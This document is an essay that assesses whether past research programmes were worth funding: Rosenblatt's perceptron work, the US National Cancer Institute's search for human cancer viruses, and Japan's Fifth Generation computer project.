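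*Perceptrons* added a verdict that people could cite. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how the proofs about single-layer machines came to be treated as proof that neural networks as a whole were hopeless. Olazaran attributes this official version to the rise of symbolic AI, whose leaders had the grants and the computers and benefited from having no rival. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for their own.

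Olazaran convincingly explains how a narrow result came to be treated as a general one, since no theorem connected the two. His broader view, that technical superiority can't explain why a controversy ends, fits his own interviews less well. Widrow thought *Perceptrons* was largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks he was building. He gave up because he couldn't train them, and would have had the same problem if symbolic AI had never existed.

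The participants' accounts changed as neural networks came back into favour. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared until the book "put a stop to those". Papert's essay *One AI or Many?*, published in 1988 after networks had returned, made fun of the whole story. It casts symbolic AI as a jealous sister who wants Lord DARPA's money for herself (DARPA was ARPA's later name), and Papert and Minsky as the huntsmen she sends to kill Snow White. Papert insisted that the book had proved much less than people thought. He was right about the theorems, but by then he also had a reason to play down the book's role.

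### From perceptrons to deep learning

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method now known as backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers. The old units jumped from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change to a weight usually had no effect on the output, and there was no way to tell whether it was an improvement. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly. They could then work backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it.

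The link between backpropagation and the earlier programme is well documented. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used exclusive-or as a test problem and presented their result as answering Minsky and Papert's challenge. They also described their rule as a generalisation of the single-layer rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff devised in 1959. Rosenblatt's own learning rule is less closely related. He used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962, but for a different procedure that never worked well enough to solve the problem of training multilayer networks.

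Other people had reached the same mathematics without perceptrons. Henry Kelley used a version of it in 1960 to calculate flight paths, and Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970 for tracking rounding errors in computer programs. In 1967, two years before Minsky and Papert published their guess, Shun'ichi Amari in Japan proposed training networks with more than one layer through small adjustments that reduce error. On the substitute test, then, Rosenblatt's programme gets little credit for the algorithm, but more for giving people a reason to want one. Someone with a method for computing derivatives wouldn't necessarily think of building a machine that learns to see.

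In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in a contest to label photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. The network used two general ideas from Rosenblatt's work, units that add weighted evidence and learning from examples instead of rules. Almost everything that made it succeed was newer. It had eight trainable layers and about 60 million weights, whereas the Mark 1 would have had only 4,096 weights even if every association unit had been connected to every output. The network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, most of them from the internet, on two graphics processors of a kind developed for video games.

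The network also overcame the problem with the two squares, because it applied the same weights at every position in the picture. Rosenblatt had sketched a similar design in 1962, in which units that respond to one feature in different places all feed into a single unit in the next layer. But this design is usually traced through Kunihiko Fukushima, who modelled his 1980 network on the visual system of cats, and Yann LeCun, who trained such networks with backpropagation from 1989. Rosenblatt's sketch may only resemble their networks, without having influenced them.

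The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hinton and John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The prize does little to connect the perceptron to that later success, since it mainly honoured a different family of networks. Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies, using mathematics from the physics of magnets, and Hinton developed a version of it that learns. Retellings tend to omit such distinctions. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, an anonymous online history, treats 2012 as the "full validation" of the whole approach, though it also lists what had been missing, including graphics processors and a large enough set of pictures.

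A less famous legacy came much sooner. From 1965, engineers at Bell Laboratories used Widrow and Hoff's rule to correct distortion on telephone lines, which according to Olazaran let a line carry four times as much data. They also used it to cancel echoes. Widrow was hardly neutral when he called it probably the most widely used algorithm of its kind, but the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave him its Alexander Graham Bell prize in 1986. This by-product can be traced clearly to the early research and was useful within a decade. But it came from Widrow's project, and defenders of the perceptron rarely mention it.

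### Whether more money in 1970 would have helped

Rosenblatt's last project was a machine named Tobermory, which he wanted to see, hear and speak. Its parts filled a large room. A big grant in 1970 would probably have paid for a bigger machine, but the field lacked a way to train several layers. Marshall Yovits of ONR, who had funded Rosenblatt and defended him against his critics, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. He said this about twenty years later, so hindsight may have influenced him, but Rosenblatt had written in 1962 that training several layers was a problem that needed theory.

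Many people still think the freeze was a disaster. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". The best argument for this view is about the loss of researchers more than of machines. By 1970 the mathematics of backpropagation was in print, and a large computer of the day could easily have handled the exclusive-or problem that Rumelhart's group used in 1986. The field lacked somebody who knew both the mathematics and the problem and had a job that allowed them to work on it. If a few dozen researchers had kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, one of them might well have combined the two ten years earlier. Industry might then have built special chips and collected pictures sooner. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks in those years, remembered indifference and hostility from Minsky and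 Papert at MIT.

The freeze probably delayed the algorithm. But Widrow's group, the Stanford Research Institute and Rosenblatt had all worked on several layers when funding was at its best, and none of them found a general method, so a few more years of funding might have produced nothing. An earlier algorithm would also have had to wait for hardware. The two graphics processors used in 2012 could in theory do about 3 trillion calculations a second, and they took five or six days to train the network. The fastest computer of 1970 could do about 36 million a second, and at those speeds it would have needed more than a thousand years. The gaming chips and the internet photographs came from industries unconnected with neural networks. A fair guess is that the freeze delayed the algorithm by five to ten years and the breakthrough of 2012 by much less.

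If that is right, funders made a mistake when they stopped paying for small, cheap theoretical work on networks with several layers, a problem Minsky and Papert had described as open, but not when they refused Rosenblatt a bigger machine. The later success of neural networks shows that his central idea was good. But his programme also included particular machines, a learning rule for one layer and a set of promises, and these didn't become better when other people solved the problem he was stuck on. Philosophers such as Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend stressed that an abandoned programme can always revive, but a funder in 1970 needed some sign that this one would.

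The decision to fund the research in the 1950s is easier to defend. Nobody had a better theory of how machines might learn, ONR's grants were small, and the convergence theorem was a real early result. Even Minsky and Papert wrote that the experts who complained about the early enthusiasts' exaggerated claims had been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

Minsky and Papert estimated that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and wrote that the results were generally disappointing. The conferences on "self-organisation" around 1960 featured various other schemes, most of them now forgotten. Anyone who cites the perceptron as a reason for patience needs to explain how a funder in 1965 could have told it apart from those schemes. Even in the 2000s, some people, including Yudkowsky, still had doubts about neural networks.

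## The American search for human cancer viruses

Rosenblatt's defenders complain that funders gave him too little. The search for human cancer viruses, by contrast, was one of the best-funded biology projects of the twentieth century and cost more than the Human Genome Project. In 1964 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's main funder of cancer research, set up a Special Virus Leukemia Program. It later extended the search to other cancers, renamed it the Virus Cancer Program, and wound it down around 1978. MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* reports that the historian Robin Scheffler, who wrote *A Contagious Cause* about the search, puts its cost at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years.

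The search was funded to produce a vaccine, but it didn't. Scheffler and several former NCI officials still credit it with the arguably more important discovery that cancer comes from changes in a cell's own genes.

### A vaccine for an undiscovered virus

Peyton Rous found in 1911 that a virus could cause tumours in chickens. Few cancer researchers thought this mattered for people until the 1950s, when Ludwik Gross gave mice leukaemia by injecting them with filtered extracts from leukaemic mice. Other researchers soon found more animal tumour viruses. The polio vaccine had also just shown what a well-funded campaign against a virus could achieve, and many polio virologists now needed a new problem to work on.

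In *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, Carl Baker writes that the aim was to find out whether viruses caused any human tumours and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them. If that was the aim, a well-supported "no" would have been a success. But Baker, who directed the NCI from 1969 to 1972, was writing decades later, and the government promised more at the time. Scheffler describes a 1966 public film that opens with a girl with leukaemia riding her bicycle and ends with the hope that vaccination will bring the "long-awaited cure for cancer".

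Baker recalled in an interview reprinted by The Cancer Letter, a trade newsletter, that Congress provided $10 million and the NCI's director then asked for a plan. Baker and two colleagues wrote one in three weeks. They borrowed management methods from the defence department and NASA, and relied heavily on contracts. Under a contract, the government decides what it wants done and pays someone to do it, whereas a grant funds a project that a scientist proposes and other scientists judge. Contractors bred animals, grew viruses in bulk and shipped them to laboratories around the country.

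Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that he had looked for the discovery that had led everyone to spend so much, and couldn't find one. He compares the programme to a space mission whose destination might not exist. Baker argued at the time that cancer was too deadly to wait for agreement, and he liked to tell meetings how many people had died of it in the last few minutes. The planners therefore prepared for every stage at once, from finding a virus to mass-producing a vaccine, even though they didn't yet have a known virus to target, as polio researchers had. This approach saves time if a virus turns up, but otherwise the work on the later stages is wasted.

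In 1970 Leon Dmochowski, a virologist in Houston, and his colleagues announced a candidate human cancer virus, ESP-1. It seemed genuine for a while but later proved to be a laboratory artefact.

### The Zinder report

By 1973 so many scientists were complaining about the programme that the NCI's advisory board asked the geneticist Norton Zinder to lead a review. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarised the results in March 1974. In fiscal 1972 the programme had spent $42 million on 131 contracts, an average of about $320,000 each. The NIH, the NCI's parent agency, had spent $120 million on about 2,000 virology grants, an average of $60,000 each.

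The contract reviewers generally held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 they had often sat on the committee that judged their own work. Renewal was almost automatic, which the panel blamed for the poor quality of some of the research. Good scientists outside the programme could not get certain materials from it. The panel wrote that since 1964 the programme's targets had become fuzzy while its funding kept growing, so that it seemed "to have become an end in itself".

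The panel wanted the search to continue. It considered the sums appropriate, thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, and wanted the supply of standard viruses, cells and animals maintained and opened to everyone. It also recommended ending all existing contracts over three years and letting outsiders compete for the money.

Some advisers soon looked for a different reason to continue. In January 1976, when the programme's annual budget was $50 million, The Cancer Letter's *Virus Cancer Program Includes "Some of the Best Basic Research Anywhere"* reported on the first meeting of a new advisory committee. One member suggested that the programme should not depend on whether viruses cause human cancer, because studying them was vital to understanding cancer anyway. This is a reasonable argument for virus research, but it is a change of aim made twelve years into the programme,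 so it can't be the standard for judging whether the programme succeeded.

### Which viruses the programme missed

MIT News writes that scientists never found "a single viral cause of cancer". A reader could easily take this to mean that no virus causes cancer, but the same article attributes about one case in six to viruses. (That is closer to the usual estimate for all infections, including bacteria.) What scientists never found is one virus behind cancer in general. They did find several that cause particular cancers:

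| Virus | Cancer | Who found it or made the link |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein–Barr virus | Burkitt lymphoma and others | Michael Epstein, Yvonne Barr and a colleague in London in 1964, in tumour samples from Uganda |
| Hepatitis B virus | Liver cancer | Baruch Blumberg discovered the virus in the 1960s; studies in Taiwan and elsewhere tied it to cancer |
| Human papillomaviruses | Cervical cancer and others | Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany, in the early 1980s |
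| Human T-cell leukaemia virus | A rare adult leukaemia | Robert Gallo's group at the NCI, in 1980 |

When the programme ended, it had neither established that any virus causes a human cancer nor produced a vaccine. Two of these viruses were already known, and the NCI had paid for surveys in Africa, but researchers took years longer to settle whether they caused cancer. Gallo's discovery came closest to what the planners wanted, because an NCI laboratory made it and the virus was an RNA tumour virus, the type on which the programme had spent much of its effort. But the discovery came too late for the programme, and the virus affects few people.

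The NCI also came close to backing a cancer vaccine that would have worked. In 1978 its new director, Arthur Upton, asked a group of eminent scientists, including Blumberg and the MIT virologist David Baltimore, to review the field. By Scheffler's account, Blumberg argued for a vaccine against hepatitis B, and Baltimore objected that nobody understood how the virus caused cancer. When Blumberg replied that vaccines had never required that, Baltimore said that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer in the United States. The hepatitis B vaccine has since become one of the world's most useful measures against cancer. NCI scientists later helped develop a vaccine against cancer-causing papillomaviruses, and two of them, Douglas Lowy and John Schiller, won a Lasker prize for it in 2017. But the vaccine protects against viruses that a German group linked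 to cancer after the programme had ended.

### Reverse transcriptase

The first major by-product that defenders can cite is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Genes consist of DNA, which cells copy into a related molecule, RNA, to make proteins. Some tumour viruses carry their genes as RNA, yet permanently change the cells they infect. In 1963 and 1964 Howard Temin of the University of Wisconsin proposed that such a virus makes a DNA copy of its genes, which then joins the cell's chromosomes. Most biologists were sceptical, partly because nobody knew of an enzyme that could make such a copy.

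In 1970 Temin and Baltimore independently found the enzyme. Baltimore (1970), in *Viral RNA-dependent DNA Polymerase*, mixed purified mouse leukaemia virus with the building blocks of DNA, one of them radioactive, and measured how much radioactivity ended up in new DNA. When he first treated the virus with an enzyme that destroys RNA, that amount fell by up to 96%. Two other proteins had no such effect. The virus was evidently using its RNA as the template for DNA, and biologists named the viral enzyme reverse transcriptase.

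Baltimore acknowledged grants from the US Public Health Service and the American Cancer Society, but no contract. He also thanked three people for helping to provide the mouse virus, including Frank Rauscher, who had discovered it and had headed the NCI's virus programme since 1964. Under the path test, the programme's leaders therefore get some credit for providing the virus, but not for the money or the idea.

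This credit is worth almost nothing on the substitute test, because the discovery would have come at the same time without Rauscher's mouse virus. Temin's paper, in the same issue of *Nature*, used Rous's chicken virus. Baltimore had also found the enzyme in that virus, in a sample from the virologist Peter Vogt.

*Political Viruses* (Scheffler, 2013) compares the reception of reverse transcriptase with that of ESP-1. Dmochowski became a vocal supporter of the National Cancer Act of 1971, which greatly expanded the NCI's budget and powers. Opponents of state-directed biology at the time argued against programmes like this one, citing reverse transcriptase as an example of what scientists could do without direction.

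### A cancer gene in healthy chickens

Research on oncogenes, genes that can turn a cell cancerous, makes a better case for the programme. By the early 1970s virologists knew that Rous's virus contained an oncogene, later named *src*, and could multiply without it. In *How Tumor Virology Evolved into Cancer Biology and Transformed Oncology*, Varmus (2017) recalls how the San Francisco group he ran with Michael Bishop worked out where the gene came from.

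They started with a mutant virus from Vogt that could still multiply but had lost the cancer gene. Using reverse transcriptase, they made radioactive DNA copies of the normal virus's genes, let these pair with genetic material from the mutant, and discarded the copies that paired. The remaining DNA came from *src*, the gene the mutant lacked, and served as a probe for it. The probe matched DNA from uninfected chickens. It also matched DNA from ducks, quails and emus, though more weakly in birds more distantly related to chickens. This is the pattern to expect if *src* is an ordinary bird gene that the virus picked up from a chicken.

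Bishop and Varmus published this work in 1976 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1989. It implied that a cell already carries genes that can make it cancerous if they mutate or become too active, which also explained why chemicals and radiation cause cancer. The work contradicted a theory that two NCI virologists, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, had proposed in 1969. They thought cancer genes belonged to viruses that animals had inherited from their ancestors and carried in every cell. If they had been right, a vaccine against these viruses might have prevented many cancers. Huebner's group was still testing such vaccines in mice.

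There is good evidence that the programme helped fund the *src* work. In January 1976, before the main paper appeared, The Cancer Letter listed the result among the research that the programme supported. The programme had an interest in claiming good work, but it could hardly have chosen this example because of the Nobel Prize, which came thirteen years later. The listing doesn't show how much of the money came from a contract and how much from ordinary grants, or whether the group would have managed without the contract. Every study that traces medical advances to earlier research has the same difficulty, because a funder's name on a paper doesn't show that the money was necessary.

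### The AIDS virus

Baker's strongest claim is about AIDS. He writes that the NCI's programmes "provided the basis for the discovery of AIDS". Taken literally, this is wrong, because doctors discovered AIDS in 1981 when they noticed clusters of young men with rare infections and tumours. He can reasonably claim only that the programmes helped researchers find the virus.

In 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris cultured cells from a patient's swollen lymph node. They tested the culture for reverse transcriptase, found it, and concluded that the cells were producing a virus of the RNA tumour virus family. The Virus Cancer Program had ended about five years earlier, so its contracts can't have paid for this experiment, and the programme had contributed very little to the discovery that made the test possible.

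The programme's better links to the discovery of the AIDS virus are through people. Robert Gallo's laboratory at the National Cancer Institute had described the growth factor that kept T cells alive, and its work on the human leukaemia virus had shown that retroviruses infect people. Françoise Barré-Sinoussi had also spent time at the institute in the 1970s, studying mouse leukaemia viruses. Gallo's role in finding the AIDS virus was long disputed, and the 2008 Nobel Prize for discovering the virus went to Barré-Sinoussi and Luc Montagnier.

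If the programme sped up the discovery even slightly, the benefit could be large, because every month without a blood test for the virus meant more infected transfusions. But nobody has shown how many months, if any, the programme saved. The general knowledge of RNA tumour viruses came from the whole field, and ordinary grants paid for much of that research.

### Who wrote the legacy claim

Baker's history begins its case with a remark by James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In 1982 Watson told Vincent DeVita, then director of the NCI, that there was an "unfair public misconception that the NCI Tumor Virus Program was a failure". He based this on the strong possibility that most cancer genes in viruses had human counterparts, and he advised the NCI to publicize "how well the public purse has, in fact, been used". Baker took the quotation from a 1984 monograph in the NCI's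 own series.

Watson knew the subject well and had criticised the government's cancer effort, which makes his praise more credible. But he had joined the NCI's advisory board in 1972, and he ran Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which hosted the main annual meeting on tumour viruses. Other remarks from this period weaken the case for the programme's methods. The Cancer Letter's *DCCP Funds 57 Percent Of Epidemiology R01a In FY 1981* (1981) reported that, according to "Watson", presumably the same man, switching from contracts to grants had not hurt virus research. If so, the research could continue without the contract system that had made the programme unusual.

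Baker was an even less detached judge. He had helped to write the original plan, had brought contracts into the NCI's research, and lost his job as director in May 1972. His history cites a magazine from January 2003 and he died in 2009, so he finished it between those dates. He thanks the NIH's official historian for encouragement and advice but doesn't say the history was commissioned. He says he wrote it to get recognition for the administrators, who he felt had rarely received any. He also gathered some of the evidence himself. In the NIH's *Interview of Dr. Robert Gallo* (1995), he asks Gallo questions he had written about the programme he used to run.

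Baker may still be right, and his knowledge of contracts and budgets is hard to replace. But his account stops in 1972, two years before the Zinder report. He also dates the discovery of oncogenes to 1969, the year of Huebner and Todaro's theory, which credits the programme with the discovery. An experiment seven years later showed that Huebner and Todaro were wrong about where these genes came from. Baker quotes two scientists on AIDS, but only Stephen O'Brien, an NCI geneticist, credits the programme's money. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, credits "a lot of creative people many years ago".

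The NCI had been giving a similar account since the early 1980s. In *Oncogenes*, part of a government booklet on a decade of cancer research, Fox quoted Gallo as saying that there was more progress in 1981 and 1982 than in most of the preceding decade. In 1984 DeVita and a colleague called oncogenes a "shining example of research success" in *Governance of science at the National Cancer Institute*. Both descriptions are fair to oncogene research, but neither shows that searching for vaccines was a good way to achieve that success.

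### How much sooner, and at what price

Scheffler, who has less to gain than the officials, also thinks the programme mattered. In his view, the NCI made possible the discovery of links between RNA tumour viruses and cancer genes, which "probably would not have happened for quite a while otherwise". The contractors, laboratories and virus stocks remained after the search for a vaccine ended, and biologists used them to study genes. In a review of Scheffler's *A Contagious Cause*, Abir-Am (2020) calls this an "argument of redemption" and is not fully persuaded. She finds that it rests mainly on oncogenes, and that Scheffler alludes to the benefits for AIDS research and the Human Genome Project without discussing them in detail.

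Many molecular biologists resisted the programme while it was running, and one satire had scientists isolating the "nobelitis" virus under an NCI contract. These critics thought discoveries came from researchers who chose their own problems, and the discovery of reverse transcriptase is a good example. But they were also defending the grant system that paid them, and Abir-Am points out that some of them, including Watson and Baltimore, ran large research organisations of their own.

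To apply the substitute test, we need to separate the programme from the field. Varmus is often asked whether gene sequencing would have turned up *src* anyway, perhaps 25 years later. For oncogenes in general, that estimate is too long. In the early 1980s Robert Weinberg and others found a cancer gene in human bladder tumour cells by transferring the tumour's DNA into healthy mouse cells and seeing which ones turned cancerous. This method didn't require a virus, and the discovery came only about six years after the *src* paper. But it still depended partly on tumour virology, since Weinberg came from that field and the gene turned out to be one already known from rat viruses. Without tumour virology, the delay might have been ten years or more.

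But tumour virology would have existed without the programme. In fiscal 1972 the NIH spent about $58 million on grants for cancer-related virus research, compared with the programme's $42 million. Those grants paid for Baltimore's discovery, and without the programme some of the best groups would have had a good chance of winning more of them. My best estimate is that the programme brought the discovery of oncogenes forward by one or two years.

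 It could have been less, because the *src* group might have found the money elsewhere.

An extra year or two would still be valuable. Biologists found the gene *abl* through a mouse leukaemia virus that programme scientists were studying by 1976. The gene is also active in a human leukaemia, and in 2001 doctors reported that imatinib, a drug that blocks the gene's product, worked extraordinarily well against that disease. But the drug also depended on gene cloning and faster ways of screening chemicals, which came from outside the programme, so finding the gene a year earlier would not necessarily have brought the drug a year earlier.

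The programme's cost is also uncertain. Scheffler's total averages about $430 million a year in 2017 dollars. Adjusting for consumer price inflation puts the 1972 contracts at about $250 million and the 1976 budget at about $215 million. Scheffler's figure is probably higher because it includes grants for virus research or because it adjusts for research costs, which rose faster than consumer prices. Even if the programme cost half his total, justifying it would require showing that it achieved more than the same money would have achieved elsewhere. An average contract cost as much as five virology grants, although contracts also had to cover animals and bulk supplies. Abir-Am mentions better clinical treatment and the study of environmental causes as other possible uses for the money.

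The best reply to this is that Congress was paying for a vaccine and might not have given the same money for grants in molecular biology. Federal spending on cancer research rose from $180 million in 1970 to $589 million in 1974, according to figures in The Cancer Letter, so the virus programme was not simply taking its share from a fixed budget. If science would otherwise have received none of this money, the by-products look much cheaper for science, but not for taxpayers, who had paid for a vaccine that the planners had no good grounds to promise.

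Starting the search in 1964 was reasonable. Viruses caused cancer in many animals, a vaccine would have been extremely valuable, and the premise turned out to be partly right. The scale is harder to defend. The President's Cancer Panel, which oversaw the national effort, accepted in a report held by the National Cancer Institute that targeted research is likely to be wasteful without an adequate scientific base. A smaller programme could have kept the virus supplies, opened them to everyone, funded work on competing ideas about the cause of cancer, and delayed vaccine production until researchers had found a virus to vaccinate against.

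## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

Defenders of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project often start with the people who worked on it, whereas defenders of the cancer virus programme can name a discovery. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the project in 1982 to develop computers that would reason by logic, translate languages and understand speech. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, counts 90 members of the central institute in the tenth year and another 500 people at subcontractors.

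### What the planners promised

A committee of professors, company engineers and government researchers, set up by the nonprofit JIPDEC, started planning the project in 1979. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) presents the committee's findings and measures speed in logical inferences per second. An inference is a single step, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. Computers at the time could make 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second. The committee wanted 100 million to 1 billion, and a prototype by 1990.

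It also set targets for what the machines would do:

- translate between several languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, at no more than 30% of the cost of human translators, who would correct the rest
- take dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and correct the speaker's mistakes
- answer questions in professional fields, using at least 10,000 rules of inference

The committee hoped fifth-generation computers would help with energy shortages and an ageing population, and even saw signs that they might make Japan self-sufficient in food.

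Sympathetic reviewers later played these targets down. The German computer scientist Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. But the public had good reason to, because JIPDEC itself gave the application systems "final target performances". By 1992 the aims had shrunk. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, from ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes the aim as a new technology that combines knowledge processing with parallel processing. It lists natural language processing among the technology's future applications. The project had three stages, and ICOT planned each in detail only at the end of the one before. This is a sensible way to run research, but it also makes it easy to drop an aim without announcing a failure.

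In one passage of the 1981 report, the committee called the project an experiment in organising advanced research and hoped it would create an environment for original work. This passage helps the project's defenders because it shows that the benefits to Japanese research culture were partly intended.

### Programs made of facts and rules

The technical bet was on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, and the computer runs it by drawing conclusions. A small program might contain two facts and one rule:

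- Ann is a parent of Bob.
- Bob is a parent of Cara.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

To find Ann's grandchildren, the computer sets X to Ann and looks for a Y. It finds Bob in the first fact, then looks for a child of Bob and finds Cara in the second. If Ann also had a childless son, the computer might try him first, find no grandchild, and go back to try Bob. Prolog, a logic programming language from the early 1970s, does this search automatically.

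This seemed ideal for parallel hardware. An ordinary program specifies what to do and in what order, whereas the rule about grandparents only states what follows from what. If Ann had ten children, ten processors could each check one. But two processors working on the two halves of the rule at once can pick different values for Y, so the system has to keep track of which answers belong together.

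ICOT, the institute that ran the project, designed a language called KL1 for running logic programs on many processors at once. Each rule in KL1 starts with a test, called the guard. The computer can check the guards of several rules at the same time, but once it picks a rule whose guard holds, it discards the others for good. If a guard needs a value that another processor is still working out, the rule waits. This makes it much easier to keep hundreds of processors busy without conflicts, but it gives up Prolog's automatic search, which was a large part of the appeal of logic programming. If a KL1 program picks a rule that leads to a dead end, it doesn't go back and try another unless the programmer has written that search by hand.

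### Faster machines from elsewhere

ICOT and its partner companies built five models of parallel inference machine, with about 1,000 processors in total, and an operating system for them. ICOT reported that parallel programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. The best example was MGTP, a program that searches for mathematical proofs. Nobody can tell in advance which branches of such a search will be long, so the system has to assign work during the search. MGTP's speed still rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, which was an achievement for 1991.

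These figures compare the machines with their own processors, but a customer would compare them with whatever else was for sale. A machine with 250 processors might run a program 200 times faster than one of them alone. If a rival's ordinary chip is ten times faster than each of those processors, the machine is only 20 times faster than that chip, and its lead shrinks each time the rival releases a faster one.

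Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, notes that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog RISC processors, general-purpose chips that used simple instructions and got faster every year. RISC makers could spread the cost of each new design over many customers, but ICOT's designers had almost none. In 1993 ICOT released KLIC, which translates KL1 programs into the common language C so that they run on ordinary computers. Uchida reports that KLIC reached 3.7 million inferences a second on a workstation from the American company DEC, 37 to 370 times the speed the planners had given for computers in 1981. Twenty-seven such workstations, if they could share the work perfectly, would have reached the planners' lower target of 100 million. These comparisons are rough, because an inference in KL1 is not quite the same as one in Prolog.

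The planners had also misjudged why AI was progressing slowly. JIPDEC said that researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, that computers were too slow at inference, and that preparing the data and programs took too much labour. It considered slow computers the most serious problem. But faster inference is little help if people still have to write down all the rules of a language by hand. Researchers elsewhere got further with statistical methods that learned from recordings and translated texts, and later with neural networks. The planners were right that AI needed much more computing power, but these methods need fast arithmetic, and the planners had complained that existing computers did little besides arithmetic.

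MITI's assessment committee rated the results highly as academic work but concluded that they were too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years.

### In search of outside users

Most of the favourable verdicts come from people with ties to the project. In June 1992, while its future was still undecided, ICOT invited foreign researchers to evaluate its work in front of ministry officials. Shapiro (1992), one of the guests, called the event "well-orchestrated psychological warfare against the two MITI officials attending". By his account, members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more time. His description is more believable because he belonged to the same field.

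The guests' technical praise had substance. Bibel credited the project with showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. He thought its economic impact was close to zero in 1992 but would probably become enormous, and more than thirty years later there is no sign that it has.

Concurrent logic programming, the family of languages to which KL1 belongs, is the strongest candidate for passing the path test. Kazunori Ueda designed the language behind KL1, and researchers abroad built on his work. But Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in London had published the first language in the family in 1981, before ICOT existed, and Shapiro in Israel soon designed another. The field would have existed without ICOT, though it would have been smaller and less developed. It also never spread far beyond research. Many programmers today use "futures", which let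 one part of a program wait for a value that another part is computing. KL1 works in a similar way, but computer scientists had described futures by 1977, so the similarity isn't evidence that futures came from KL1.

MGTP had a more concrete success. ICOT and Australian researchers used it to settle open problems about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. This gave researchers outside the project a result they wanted. But programs from Australia and the United States soon settled similar problems on ordinary computers, so MGTP's lead was probably a year or two at most.

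ICOT also gave its software away, which was generous for a government project at the time. Uchida counts 12,000 files transferred to 2,200 sites in 45 countries by late 1994. That is between five and six files per site, and a download is weak evidence of use. Much of the software first offered needed one of ICOT's own machines to run. KLIC removed that requirement, and dozens of universities used it to teach parallel programming. But the association that maintained KLIC last updated its website in about 1999, and a gift company later took over the address. ICOT's research partnerships with foreign laboratories and universities also formally ended with the project, though Uchida hoped that individuals would continue them.

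The project's effect on other governments is easier to document. Britain sent a mission to the October 1981 conference in Tokyo where the Japanese presented their plans, and in 1984 it started the Alvey Programme for information technology research. Ray (1993) treats Alvey as a case study of a European response to the Fifth Generation. The United States responded with an industry consortium and a military AI programme. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers these responses the project's main impact abroad. He says that European companies and universities had very little contact before 1981, and that the project changed how governments organised such research. Treleaven had lectured at the 1981 conference, but Ray also links Alvey to the project.

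This is an odd defence of the project, however. Governments reacted to the announcement, before ICOT had built anything, so the following decade of research deserves little of the credit. Western governments were already worried about Japanese electronics and might have found another reason to act a few years later. JIPDEC had also promised Japan world leadership and bargaining power, so provoking competitors was hardly a success by its standards. The most durable result may be the version of Prolog from an institute of computer science that Sweden founded in 1985, partly in answer to ICOT. It was still getting new releases in 2023, although good versions of Prolog existed without it.

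### The claim that it trained people

Tick, an American who had spent a year at ICOT, thought most foreign reviewers had missed its subtler success, the training of a generation of computer scientists. He reported that engineers from competing companies worked together, which was rare in Japan, and that they had electronic mail, met professors regularly and presented their results abroad. He also said that an unusually large share earned doctorates, and that several changed employers in a country where people expected to stay with one company for life. Uchida adds that about 30 people from the project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993.

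There is no reason to doubt that the project helped its engineers' careers, but something similar would have happened whatever the project had done. If a government puts 90 capable young engineers in one building for several years, with good equipment and foreign visitors, some of them will earn doctorates and become professors. They will learn a lot even if the machine they are building is a mistake. Since this is true of nearly every large programme, good or bad, it can't help us judge whether this one was good.

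The project's value as training depends on what the same people would otherwise have done. Most of them had jobs at electronics companies, which lent them to ICOT and expected them back. Without the project, many would have designed ordinary processors or parallel machines for numerical work. They would have learned less about logic programming and more about what the industry turned out to need. Tick concedes that building the inference machines gave manufacturers only limited experience in processor design, and that a more conventional design would presumably have given them the same experience. The project may therefore have left some engineers worse trained than they would otherwise have been.

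The effect of ICOT's training is also hard to separate from the companies' choice of trainees. If companies sent promising people, those people would have done well anywhere. Tick compares ICOT's output of doctorates with that of similar Japanese organisations, but admits the comparison is difficult. A better test would follow engineers whom the same companies considered for ICOT but did not send. Tick also thought larger forces in Japan were already loosening lifetime employment, so the job changes may have happened without ICOT, only a few years later.

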